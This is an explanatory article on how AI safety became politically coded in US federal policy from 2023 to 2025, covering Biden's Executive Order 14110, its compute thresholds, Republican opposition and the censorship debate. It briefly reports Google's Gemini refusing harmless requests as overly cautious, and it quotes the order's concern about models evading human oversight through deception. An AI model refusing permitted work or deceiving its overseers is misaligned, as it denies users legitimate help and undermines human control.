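# How AI safety became politically coded in United States federal policy, 2023–2025

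## What AI safety meant in Washington and what political coding is

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence." Donald Trump revoked it within hours of returning to office in January 2025, and by the end of that year federal bodies had dropped the word "safety" and senior officials were mocking it. This change is easy to misread, partly because people in Washington had never agreed on what "AI safety" covered. By 2023 the phrase referred to at least three concerns, each with its own backers: catastrophe, national security, and bias and civil rights.

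### Three concerns under one phrase

The researchers who had used the term "AI safety" longest meant preventing catastrophe. They feared misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to help make a biological weapon. They also feared loss of control, in which a very capable system pursues goals that nobody intended and people cannot stop it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces this thinking from the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated the worry as a list of engineering problems. One of these, scalable oversight, is how people can supervise a system whose work they can no longer fully check. By 2023 the best-known advocates were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had done much of the founding work on today's AI. Effective altruism, a movement that looks for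 the causes where money and effort do the most good, strongly influenced the field.

Defence officials, military contractors and the think tanks around them wanted to keep dangerous technology away from terrorists and to stay ahead of China. When the Senate held a private forum on AI and national security in December 2023, the guests included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the heads of Palantir and Anduril, two firms that sell technology to the military. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, counted two civil-society groups and one labour union among the 21 people invited. Even in this field, the meaning of "safety" was disputed. Engineers of weapons and critical infrastructure use an international standard that defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI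 companies replaced that definition with a looser one and used it to promote frameworks that depart from military standards.

Civil-rights groups and the researchers close to them cared about harm already happening, such as a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care, or hiring tools that marked down women's résumés. Their leaders included Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Timnit Gebru, who lost her post as co-leader of Google's AI ethics team in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. They mostly spoke of ethics, fairness or accountability, and many considered talk of extinction a distraction.

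These groups knew one another by their vocabulary. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023), an essay published the month before Biden's order, calls them "doomsayers", who talk about safety, "warriors", who talk about security, and "reformers", who talk about ethics or integrity. The essay sides with the reformers and describes the others unkindly, but some evidence supports the separation. Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83% of collaborations stayed inside one camp. That figure probably overstates the distance, since they also found that about half of the researchers with two or more papers had written in the vocabulary of both. *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) had already called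 the opposition a false binary.

Some on the civil-rights side hold that the field of AI safety has excluded them altogether. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found that only eight of 2,182 safety papers at ten leading conferences mentioned race. Part of that result comes from the method, which put each paper in a single class and defined safety by misalignment, misuse and catastrophe. A paper mainly about racial bias would have been classed as ethics, whatever its author called it. Still, the complaint is a useful corrective to the idea that AI safety was a civil-rights programme from the start, since in the research world it was closer to the opposite.

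Politicians grouped together issues that researchers treated separately. A bill or an order on "safe" AI could contain a test for bioweapons risk, an export control and a rule against discrimination. For a while this breadth helped by giving more people a reason to support the measure, but it also gave anyone who objected to one item a reason to distrust the whole. A senator who disliked federal anti-discrimination rules could turn against AI safety without having any view on biological weapons.

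### The record before October 2023

AI safety was not clearly associated with either party at that point, and Trump had already used much of the vocabulary in Biden's order. In February 2019 Trump signed *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an order that dealt mainly with research and economic competition. But he listed public trust and civil liberties among its five principles, and he told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, to plan for standards that would support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems".

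Trump's order of December 2020 had "Trustworthy" in its title and set out nine principles for the government's own use of AI (Federal Register, 2020). One was headed "Safe, secure, and resilient", and another required respect for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Agencies had to list their uses of AI, check them against the principles, and fix or retire any that fell short. Trump's order had therefore already used all three adjectives in the title of Biden's.

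The likeness is limited. Trump's 2020 order covered civilian agencies' use of AI, but not the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, or research and development. It imposed no duties on the companies that build models. "Safe" meant that an application should work properly and withstand attack, which is very different from testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities. Still, the two orders show that a Republican president could use these words without sounding like a Democrat.

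Congress offers better evidence, because lawmakers there were also considering catastrophic risks. In early September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a joint plan for AI legislation. They were the chair and the senior minority member of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023). The plan, archived as AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), covers all three concerns in about a page and is stricter than anything Biden went on to order. Companies building models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to test models before release and report serious incidents. Victims could sue when an AI system violated their civil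 rights, and export controls would keep advanced models and hardware from China and Russia.

Licensing had some support in national-security circles too. The executive director of CSET, a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, had told a House committee in June that the country might need a new agency to license AI software.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, ran nine private "AI Insight Forums" with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. More than 60 senators from both parties attended the first, on 13 September, Axios reported in *Schumer previews the next AI forum* (2023). The guest list in *Young, Colleagues Host First “AI Insight Forum” with Tech Leaders* (2023), from Young's office, included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI head Sam Altman. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight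 Forum*, Schumer named "bipartisan" as a watchword and proposed "prioritizing both innovation and safety". At the end of November, a month after Biden's order, Young was still surprised at how well the forums had gone. "There haven't been very significant disagreements," he told an interviewer, according to Miller.

Senators risked little by agreeing in this way, since the forums were held behind closed doors and ended without a vote. Besides the hosts, Miller lists only two senators at the session on "doomsday scenarios", both of them Democrats. Schumer opened it by asking each of the seventeen guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, noticed a division in the answers that was unrelated to party. He said afterwards that the people who answered zero were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in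 the matter.

Party was also a poor guide to where lawmakers stood on the open disagreements. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gave the example of Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, a Republican, who introduced an AI accountability bill together despite having found no common ground on app stores or online news. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, both opposed creating a new federal agency for AI. Congress passed neither the Blumenthal–Hawley plan nor any other broad AI law in 2023, which left the initiative with the president.

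### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive branch agencies. The power to issue one comes from the Constitution or from laws passed by Congress, and Trump cited both in the first line of his AI orders. The closing section of each order sets limits in nearly the same words. The order does not take away any authority that the law grants to an agency. Agencies must carry it out within existing law and with the money Congress has appropriated. The order also gives no one a right to sue the government for failing to follow it.

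A president can tell NIST to write a standard, but can bind private companies only if a statute already grants that power. An executive order alone therefore cannot create the kind of licence that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted.

A president can issue an executive order quickly, but a later president can revoke it with a signature, without a vote in Congress. AGORA now lists Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI as "defunct". What agencies did while an order was in force can last longer, because a published standard or a signed agreement remains until someone withdraws it. Principles that Congress has taken up in a statute are more secure still. For example, Congress has since required the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out orders, to consider Trump's 2020 principles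 when writing guidance on government AI. The provision is in the unofficial copy of the US Code at CustomsMobile. Revoking an order is therefore better evidence of the message a president wants to send than of what the government has stopped doing.

### Coding and polarization

A word or a cause is politically coded when listeners take it as a sign of belonging to one party, whatever its content. Partisan polarization is a measurable gap between the views of the two parties' politicians or voters. The two often occur together, but a poll described in The New Republic's *Survey* shows the difference. It asked whether all states should expand Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. When the question mentioned the Affordable Care Act, the health-care law Barack Obama signed in 2010, 36% of Republicans said yes. When it described the policy without naming the law, Republican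 support was 15 points higher and Democrats answered much as before, so some of the apparent disagreement about Medicaid was a reaction to the name.

How much the name affected the answers is uncertain, since other words in the question changed too. Gallup's *What's in a Name?* is a tighter test because random groups heard almost identical questions. It found 45% approval for the "Affordable Care Act" and 38% for "Obamacare", but it did not break these results down by party.

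Opinion can also differ by party on an issue with no visible political coding. In May and June 2023, when neither party had made AI safety a slogan, 84% of Democratic local officials and 68% of Republican ones favoured regulating AI, according to *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

People who work on AI safety have adopted the term. *Preventing AI safety politicization*, an essay addressed to effective altruists, calls AI ethics "left-coded" and describes association with it as one of the likelier ways AI safety could become partisan, though it says the parties had not yet taken clear positions. *AI safety can't afford a second cause* says AI safety is already "starting to be seen as kind of left-coded". Both essays were written during Trump's second term and give impressions from inside the movement. Neither measures how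 Republicans perceive AI safety.

Political coding would be a particular problem for anti-authoritarian AI work, meaning research and policy intended to stop governments, companies or small groups from using AI to seize or entrench power. People doing this work seek limits on whoever holds office, and they need the governing party's support. They would lose that support if the party saw their work as an opposition cause.

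A speech or a new name is easy to see, and observers can mistake it for a change of policy or of public opinion. Four questions help to keep these apart in any one case:

1. Which words changed? Titles, agency names and speeches are the most direct evidence of coding, but they are weak evidence of anything else.
2. What did the government stop doing, and what did it keep doing? Testing, contracts and staff can outlast a label, or disappear while the label stays.
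3. How did politicians line up? A White House does not speak for every member of its party, and a recorded vote is better evidence than a statement.
4. Did voters follow? Hatz and colleagues point to research in which people, on polarized issues, tend to take their opinions from politicians of their own party. If that holds for AI, a gap among voters should open some time after one opens among politicians.

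## Executive Order 14110 of October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, and nearly all of it instructs federal agencies to write guidance, send reports or hire staff. In March 2024, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation of new technology, told a Republican-led House subcommittee that he had counted 136 separate deliverables and that the order was 88 times as long as the median executive order. The hearing transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), contains most of the arguments for and against the order, made by three critics and one defender. Much of the dispute concerned section 4.2, the only part that imposed duties directly on AI companies.

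### The eight principles

Section 2 sets out eight principles for agencies to follow. AI must be "safe and secure". Policy must promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance equity and civil rights, protect consumers, and protect privacy and civil liberties. The government must manage the risks of its own AI, and the United States should lead other countries in developing the technology and its safeguards.

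Under the first principle, Biden asked for standardised tests of AI systems and for ways to reduce their risks "before they are put to use". He named biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as the most pressing security concerns. Apart from the emphasis on testing before use, most of this vocabulary was familiar from Trump's two orders.

The fourth principle has a different tone. Biden wrote that his administration "cannot--and will not--tolerate" the use of AI against people "already too often denied equal opportunity and justice". He said AI had deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and health care. He also presented the principle as a continuation of his earlier work, including the White House's non-binding 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a February 2023 order on racial equity. Trump's 2020 order had also required respect for civil rights, but Biden tied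 the subject to "my Administration's dedication to advancing equity", and many Republicans already associated the word "equity" with the diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes they opposed.

### Which models counted as dangerous

Equity plays no part in the order's definition of a dangerous model. Section 3(k) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that learns from broad data, generally without people labelling the data for it, and works across a wide range of tasks. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

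- making it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The last of the three examples is the loss of control that researchers feared, which a president had now listed alongside nuclear weapons. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against all three.

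### The duty to report

Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing such models or intended to. A company had to describe its training plans and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to disclose who held the model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run it), how it kept them secure, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

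Under Section 4.2, a company had to tell the government what it was training and what its tests had found, but the section did not stop it from releasing the model, whatever the results. This was much weaker than the licence that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed in September. Some critics made it sound stricter than it was. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the subcommittee that developers would have to submit to "government-run red teaming" and warned of a system in which innovators must seek permission, though the section required neither.

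Biden left the Commerce Department to decide which models and computing clusters the reporting duty would cover, and set thresholds to apply in the meantime. The general threshold for models was 10^26 arithmetic operations in total during training. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners of a computing cluster had to report it if it could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second and met certain networking conditions. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days, but real training runs take longer because no cluster reaches its theoretical maximum.

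In the same section, Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

### Did any model cross the line?

A rule of thumb gives the approximate computing power that went into training a language model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

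A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and about four more are used to work out how to correct the error.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

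6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, gives the same figure, which is 38% of the general threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta would have needed to train a model of this size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, about a fifth of the order's threshold of 10^26. Its highest estimate for any model released before Trump revoked the order in January 2025 is 5 × 10^25, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. This is fairly good evidence, but not proof, that no model released by then had crossed the threshold. Companies often keep the details secret, and when Epoch AI infers computing power from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gives no figure for some models, including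 OpenAI's o1.

According to Epoch AI, the first model to exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations in training was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. In early January, while Biden was still in office, Musk announced that the main phase of training was complete and had used ten times the computing power of Grok 2, according to *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* in Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 2 is 3 × 10^25, so Musk's multiple also puts Grok 3 well over the threshold. Because the duty covered planned training as well as finished models, it would have applied to xAI long before the release.

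That wording also covered companies that only intended to build a model that met the threshold. This explains why the government could ask some companies for information in December 2023, as Chilson had heard it did. The request had puzzled him because he understood that no existing model met the threshold. Chilson also feared that developers would keep their models small to avoid reporting. Musk did the opposite and advertised the increase, though by then he could expect Trump to revoke the order.

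Developers reached the biological threshold much sooner. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap finished training a protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, in June 2023. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so the same formula gives 6 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* pointed out that this was six times the threshold, four months before Biden set it. The American company EvolutionaryScale launched its ESM3 model in June 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' own announcement, reports that the model took more than 10^24 operations, over ten times the biological threshold.

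Epoch AI also found a gap in the rule. The lower threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. A general model trained with 10^25 operations could be trained on every known protein sequence, about seven billion, without meeting either reporting requirement, because the proteins would make up a minority of its data. Such a model might contain as much biological knowledge as a smaller specialised one that its developer had to report.

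### The Defense Production Act

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War to make sure that industry could supply the military. Chilson argued that the Act could not support section 4.2, for three reasons. First, the United States led the world in AI, so nothing threatened the supply. Second, even if something had, reports on safety tests would not increase production. Third, a president could not use the Act to get ahead of Congress, which was then considering 28 bills on AI. Twenty state attorneys general had made a similar complaint to the Commerce Department in February, writing that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything".

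Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, replied that Biden had used the Act because Congress had not legislated, and that it applied to only a small part of the order. This justified the decision politically but did not answer Chilson's legal points. A better legal defence was that Section 705 of the Act lets the president demand information from companies, and that the Commerce Department has long used it for compulsory surveys of industries that matter to defence. Chilson and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, overlooked these surveys when they told the subcommittee that they knew of no earlier use of the Act to extract information. It is less clear whether Section 705 also covers continuing reports on a model's dangerous abilities, and Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on that question.

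### Civil rights and the government's own AI

In section 7, Biden mostly told agencies to apply existing civil-rights law to AI. The Attorney General had a year to report on the use of AI in sentencing, bail, parole, police surveillance and crime forecasting, and to recommend limits. The health department had to plan how states should use automated systems in public benefits, including how to tell people about the systems and let them appeal to a human reviewer. The housing department was to issue guidance on software that screens tenants, and the Labor Department on AI in hiring by federal contractors. Biden only "encouraged" the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to consider requiring lenders to check their models for bias. Section 7 did not require developers to show that a model was unbiased before releasing it.

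Section 10.1 covered the government's own use of AI. It gave OMB 150 days to write rules for agencies, including a requirement that each appoint a chief AI officer. When a system affected people's rights or safety, the agency would have to follow minimum practices, such as checking data quality, telling the public that it was using AI, monitoring the results and offering human review of adverse decisions. It would also have to look for "disparate impacts", meaning outcomes that fall harder on one group whether or not anyone intended it. These rules did not cover national security systems, which Biden left to a separate memorandum. He also discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright.

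Much of this had a Republican precedent. Biden gave the new AI officers the responsibilities that Trump's 2020 order had created. Brookings describes internal rules on government AI as a rare point of continuity across Trump's first term, Biden's term and Trump's second term.

### How people received it

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, attacked the order while it was still a draft. He said it created "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures". The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, NetChoice and the Software and Information Industry Association, also strongly criticized the order. Thierer warned that the White House seemed ready to turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI", according to the R Street Institute's *Biden touts safety in AI order*.

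Democrats in Congress, including Blumenthal, welcomed the order. Don Beyer, who led the House AI Caucus, added that Congress still had to pass laws. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights also praised the order and asked Congress to go further. The American Civil Liberties Union approved of the measures against discrimination but was worried about the sections on policing and national security.

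In the first poll on the order, the AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters … Support President Biden's Executive Order on AI*, 69% of 1,132 registered voters supported it and 15% opposed it. Support was 78% among Democrats and 64% among Republicans. The institute favours regulation, and the wording of some questions made the cautious answer easy to choose. For example, 71% thought it more important to restrict AI's "potentially dangerous capabilities" than to expand access and lower prices. Few respondents are likely to have read the order, so the 69% mostly reflects their opinion of the pollster's description.

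A poll by a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, taken in September before the order, supports the result (VPA, 2023). The centre asked 1,006 adults whether a federal agency should regulate AI, and 62% said yes, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The gap between the parties was larger than in the institute's poll, but both polls found that most Republicans favoured federal action.

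### Did the order politicise safety?

Thierer blamed Biden for the partisanship that followed. In the summer of 2024, when the Republican platform promised to repeal the order, he said in the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order* that issuing the order had "quickly politicized this issue" and "derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action". He thought the White House should have worked with Congress first.

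In September 2023, Republicans could support AI safety by backing a bill they had helped write. After October, they had to take a position on a Democratic president's order, which rested on a disputed reading of a Cold War statute. Anyone who objected to that use of presidential power had a reason to oppose the order, whatever they thought about biological weapons. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, called the order "an authoritarian move" because unelected people had written it.

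Biden's main reason for acting, given in the order's first section, was that AI was advancing so fast that the country had to lead "in this moment". His defenders added that Congress would not have acted in time. Gerald Connolly of Virginia, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that the current Congress had passed 31 laws, half of them to name post offices, and that none of the 28 AI bills was likely to pass. He argued that when one branch fails to act on something urgent, another has to. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, agreed that Congress was too slow but denied that this gave the president "the right to legislate for us".

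The chronology fits poorly with Thierer's claim that the order derailed legislation. Todd Young was still praising the Senate's AI forums a month after Biden signed it. In February 2024 the Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader set up a joint task force on AI, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. Thierer welcomed it as "a sensible step forward" in an article attached to his written testimony, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "White House Overreach on AI"*. In the same document, he doubted that Congress would pass anything and mentioned the shortage of time in an election year, but he did not blame Biden's order. Connolly also quoted Republican witnesses at an earlier hearing who had called the order an important step. If the order did derail legislation, it did so slowly, and no broad bill had been close to passing.

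By March 2024 the argument had divided along party lines. All four Republicans who questioned the witnesses were hostile to the order, while Connolly and Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, defended it. The order's defenders also contributed to its political coding. Pressley contrasted the order with the Trump administration's use of "racist algorithms" in immigration enforcement. Turner Lee applauded Biden for openly using words like "equity" and "parity", and said the order was "intentionally designed" to combine its many subjects. These defenders considered that combination a merit and presented it as a Democratic achievement.

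Yet the critics spent little time on equity. Thierer's written testimony has one sentence on "algorithmic discrimination", in which he complained that Congress had not authorised the agencies to act. He called some other parts of the order reasonable. Chilson would have liked an order that protected civil rights from the government's own misuse of AI. They mainly objected to section 4.2, which dealt most directly with catastrophic risk. They could have made the same objections to the use of the Defense Production Act and to bypassing Congress if Biden had issued that section alone. Biden's use of executive power seems to have done more damage than bundling safety with equity did.

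The two subjects overlapped in one place, the order's general definition of red-teaming, which includes the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". NIST could therefore have written guidance that brought bias tests into the compulsory reports. Nancy Mace, the subcommittee's Republican chair, asked whether developers should have to give the government test data "concerning politics or religion", then recalled how former intelligence officials had wrongly dismissed the Hunter Biden laptop story as Russian disinformation. At the time, section 4.2 required far less than she feared, but the definition made such a requirement possible.

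Polling offers another test of Thierer's claim. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked nearly 1,000 people about AI policy in a second Trump term (Robertson 2024, *What voters want on AI from Trump*, Politico). The strictest possible regulation appealed to 30% of Biden voters and 31% of Trump voters. But support for repealing Biden's order was 20 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The parties differed more over the president's measure than over the policy, much as they did on Medicaid when pollsters mentioned the Affordable Care Act. Even so, only 43% of Republicans wanted repeal, nine months after Biden signed the order. Some of them may have disliked Biden's name on it, and others may have objected, as Thierer did, to making policy by decree.

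## The 2024 campaign against the order

Trump first promised to cancel Executive Order 14110 on 2 December 2023, less than five weeks after Biden signed it. At a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, he said that on his first day back in office he would revoke it and "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*.

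He justified this by claiming that Alejandro Mayorkas, Biden's Homeland Security Secretary, had just admitted to "weaponizing artificial intelligence" against Americans for their political speech. The quotation comes from The Post Millennial's *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden's executive order*. The Washington Examiner, also a conservative outlet, gave a milder account, reporting that Mayorkas had said AI was on the "right path" to addressing its risks, including misinformation.

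Trump made the pledge in a speech that CNN (2023) called his most forceful reply yet to Biden's argument that a second Trump term would threaten democracy. In it, Trump said Biden was using government against his opponents "like a Third World political tyrant" (CTV News, *Trump calls Biden the destroyer of democracy*). The promise to repeal the order therefore entered the campaign as part of an argument over which candidate was the authoritarian.

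Biden's order contained little about speech. Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* pointed out that it did not deal with content moderation, apart from a push for watermarks and standards for AI-generated content. Trump's complaint also differed from the mainly legal one that Chilson and Thierer took to Congress the following March.

### The platform

The Republican Party (2024) adopted the pledge in its July 2024 platform, promising to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", which it accused of hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The party said it would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

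TIME wrote that Republicans adopted the platform on 8 June, but the party's text is dated 8 July. Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024* records that a committee voted on it that day and convention delegates formally adopted it on 15 July. Broadband Breakfast's *GOP 2024 Platform Talks Tech* (2024) also reports that the party published the text on 8 July. TIME's article cites a poll from late June, so "June" was probably a slip.

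The party's platform did not attack the word "safety". The AI passage comes under the heading "Champion Innovation", between a promise to end the "Crypto crackdown" and one about "Freedom, Prosperity and Safety in Space". The platform also did not say which of the order's ideas were left-wing. The Republican National Committee gave Defense One no further explanation, and the Trump campaign did not reply. The order's section on equity and civil rights is the obvious candidate, but the party promised to repeal the whole order, including the reports on biological weapons. Marjorie Hershey, a political scientist at Indiana University, called the platform "a series of outtakes from Trump's rally speeches" in The Christian Science Monitor's *New GOP platform reflects Trump's dramatic reshaping of the party*, a description that fits the AI passage well.

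Republican voters seem to have distinguished between the order's subjects more carefully than the platform did. In an Ipsos poll from the autumn of 2023, cited by Defense One, more than 70% of both parties' supporters favoured many of the order's measures, such as safety and security tests for AI. Republicans were less keen on its measures for criminal justice and health care. In late June 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked whether a "careful controlled approach" was better than racing to build extremely powerful AI first. TIME reported that 75% of each party chose caution. The question's wording again favoured the cautious answer, but that would not explain why the parties gave it equally often.

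### Gemini's images

People who argued that AI models contained left-wing ideas could cite Google's Gemini chatbot as an example. In early February 2024 Google added a feature to Gemini that generated pictures of people, and within three weeks users were posting the results. When they asked for a German soldier of 1943, Gemini produced some Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. It also drew American founding fathers who were not white and a woman as pope. Users also found that it refused some requests for pictures of white people while accepting the same requests for other groups.

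On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that two things had gone wrong. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, because users around the world who ask for a picture of football players probably do not want players of only one ethnicity. But this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and treated harmless requests as sensitive. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, said in early March that the company had "messed up" and blamed insufficient testing.

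JD Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote on X that it was time to break Google up because it was a progressive company with monopoly control over information. In early March Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded documents from Google's parent company to find out whether federal officials had influenced Gemini.

There is little reason to blame the order for the images. Biden had not required any developer to change how a model depicted people, and OpenAI had announced such a change in July 2022, fifteen months before he signed the order. In a post titled "Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2", OpenAI said its image generator would produce a more diverse range of people when a request did not specify race or gender.

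That heading also helps the critics' case, because a leading company had presented an adjustment for diversity and a set of protections against misuse as one piece of work. Researchers might consider bias and catastrophic risk separate fields, but a Republican who had seen Gemini's images of soldiers could reasonably suspect that a "safe" model meant one tuned by people with progressive views. For this reason the Gemini episode had a lasting effect, and the administration used it as an example again in the July 2025 order on "woke AI".

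### The House Judiciary report

Republican staff on Jordan's committee and its Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government set out the censorship case at length in *Censorship's Next Frontier*, published on 18 December 2024, six weeks after the election. It gave the incoming administration a reason to distrust the language of AI safety as well as Biden's order.

They began with social media. They argued that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove lawful posts about COVID-19 and elections, and would do the same with AI, which could shape what people read and write far more thoroughly. There is good evidence for the claim about social media. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote to Jordan in August 2024 that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" his company for months over COVID-19 posts, including jokes. The courts had not found that this broke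 the law. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by two states and five individuals because they had not shown a close enough link between their alleged harm and the officials' requests. The Court did not decide whether the pressure was constitutional.

The next part of the case concerned federal money, and Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican on the subcommittee, summarises it in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, had given universities and non-profit groups multi-million-dollar grants for AI tools against misinformation. An earlier staff report, from February 2024, had called these tools "AI-powered censorship and propaganda tools". The staff's best document was a University of Michigan team's own pitch, which offered platforms a way of "externalizing the difficult responsibility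 of censorship".

But those tools were for finding false claims on social media and did not change what a chatbot would say. NSF had started the programme in 2021, well before Biden's order. Congress had also told NSF to support research on manipulated content, in a law that Trump signed in December 2020. The grants show that the government paid for research into moderating speech, but they are weak evidence that AI safety was a cover for it.

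The central step in the staff's argument concerned the order itself and the voluntary commitments that Biden had obtained from leading AI developers, beginning in July 2023. The staff picked out language about advancing equity, preventing "algorithmic discrimination" and reducing harmful or biased outputs. Since a chatbot's outputs are words, they argued, asking a company for fewer "harmful" outputs means asking it to suppress speech. They also objected to cooperation with foreign regulators, whose laws often restrict more speech than the First Amendment allows. They recommended that officials stay out of companies' decisions about bias and misinformation, and that Congress stop funding research on these subjects and avoid regulation that would give agencies leverage over developers.

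Adam Thierer had made a more careful version of this argument in the R Street Institute's *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of "Weaponized" Government*. He built on a warning about "alignment" from Greg Lukianoff, who leads the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. Among researchers, alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend. Thierer wrote that everyone supports safety and alignment in the abstract but people disagree about whose values a system should follow, and that a regulator with the power to decide could use that power against opponents.

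The way developers train chatbots partly supports this argument. People rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the answers they prefer. A company can use this method both to make a model refuse to help with a nerve agent and to change how it talks about immigration. NIST also grouped such subjects together in its voluntary guidance on generative AI, published in July 2024. The twelve risks it listed included chemical and biological weapons, "harmful bias" and "information integrity", which covers misinformation.

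The staff had good grounds for saying that the government's idea of safety included some control over content, but much less support for the claim that this control was its purpose. Biden's reporting requirement did not oblige companies to change any of their models' answers. The staff also had nothing about AI comparable to Zuckerberg's letter. Jordan was still looking for such evidence in March 2025, three months after they published, when he asked sixteen technology companies for any communications showing that the Biden administration had "coerced or colluded" with them to censor lawful speech in AI products.

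Republicans in the Senate later made the same charge. After Trump returned to office, Ted Cruz's staff accused the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, of censoring social media and warned that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were turning to AI. They urged members of Congress to remember CISA when considering whether to create "AI-focused government agencies", in a report published by the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. On this view, even a body set up with bipartisan support to protect national security could become a censor, so a promise to test only for dangerous weapons would not be reassuring.

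### The tech right's complaint

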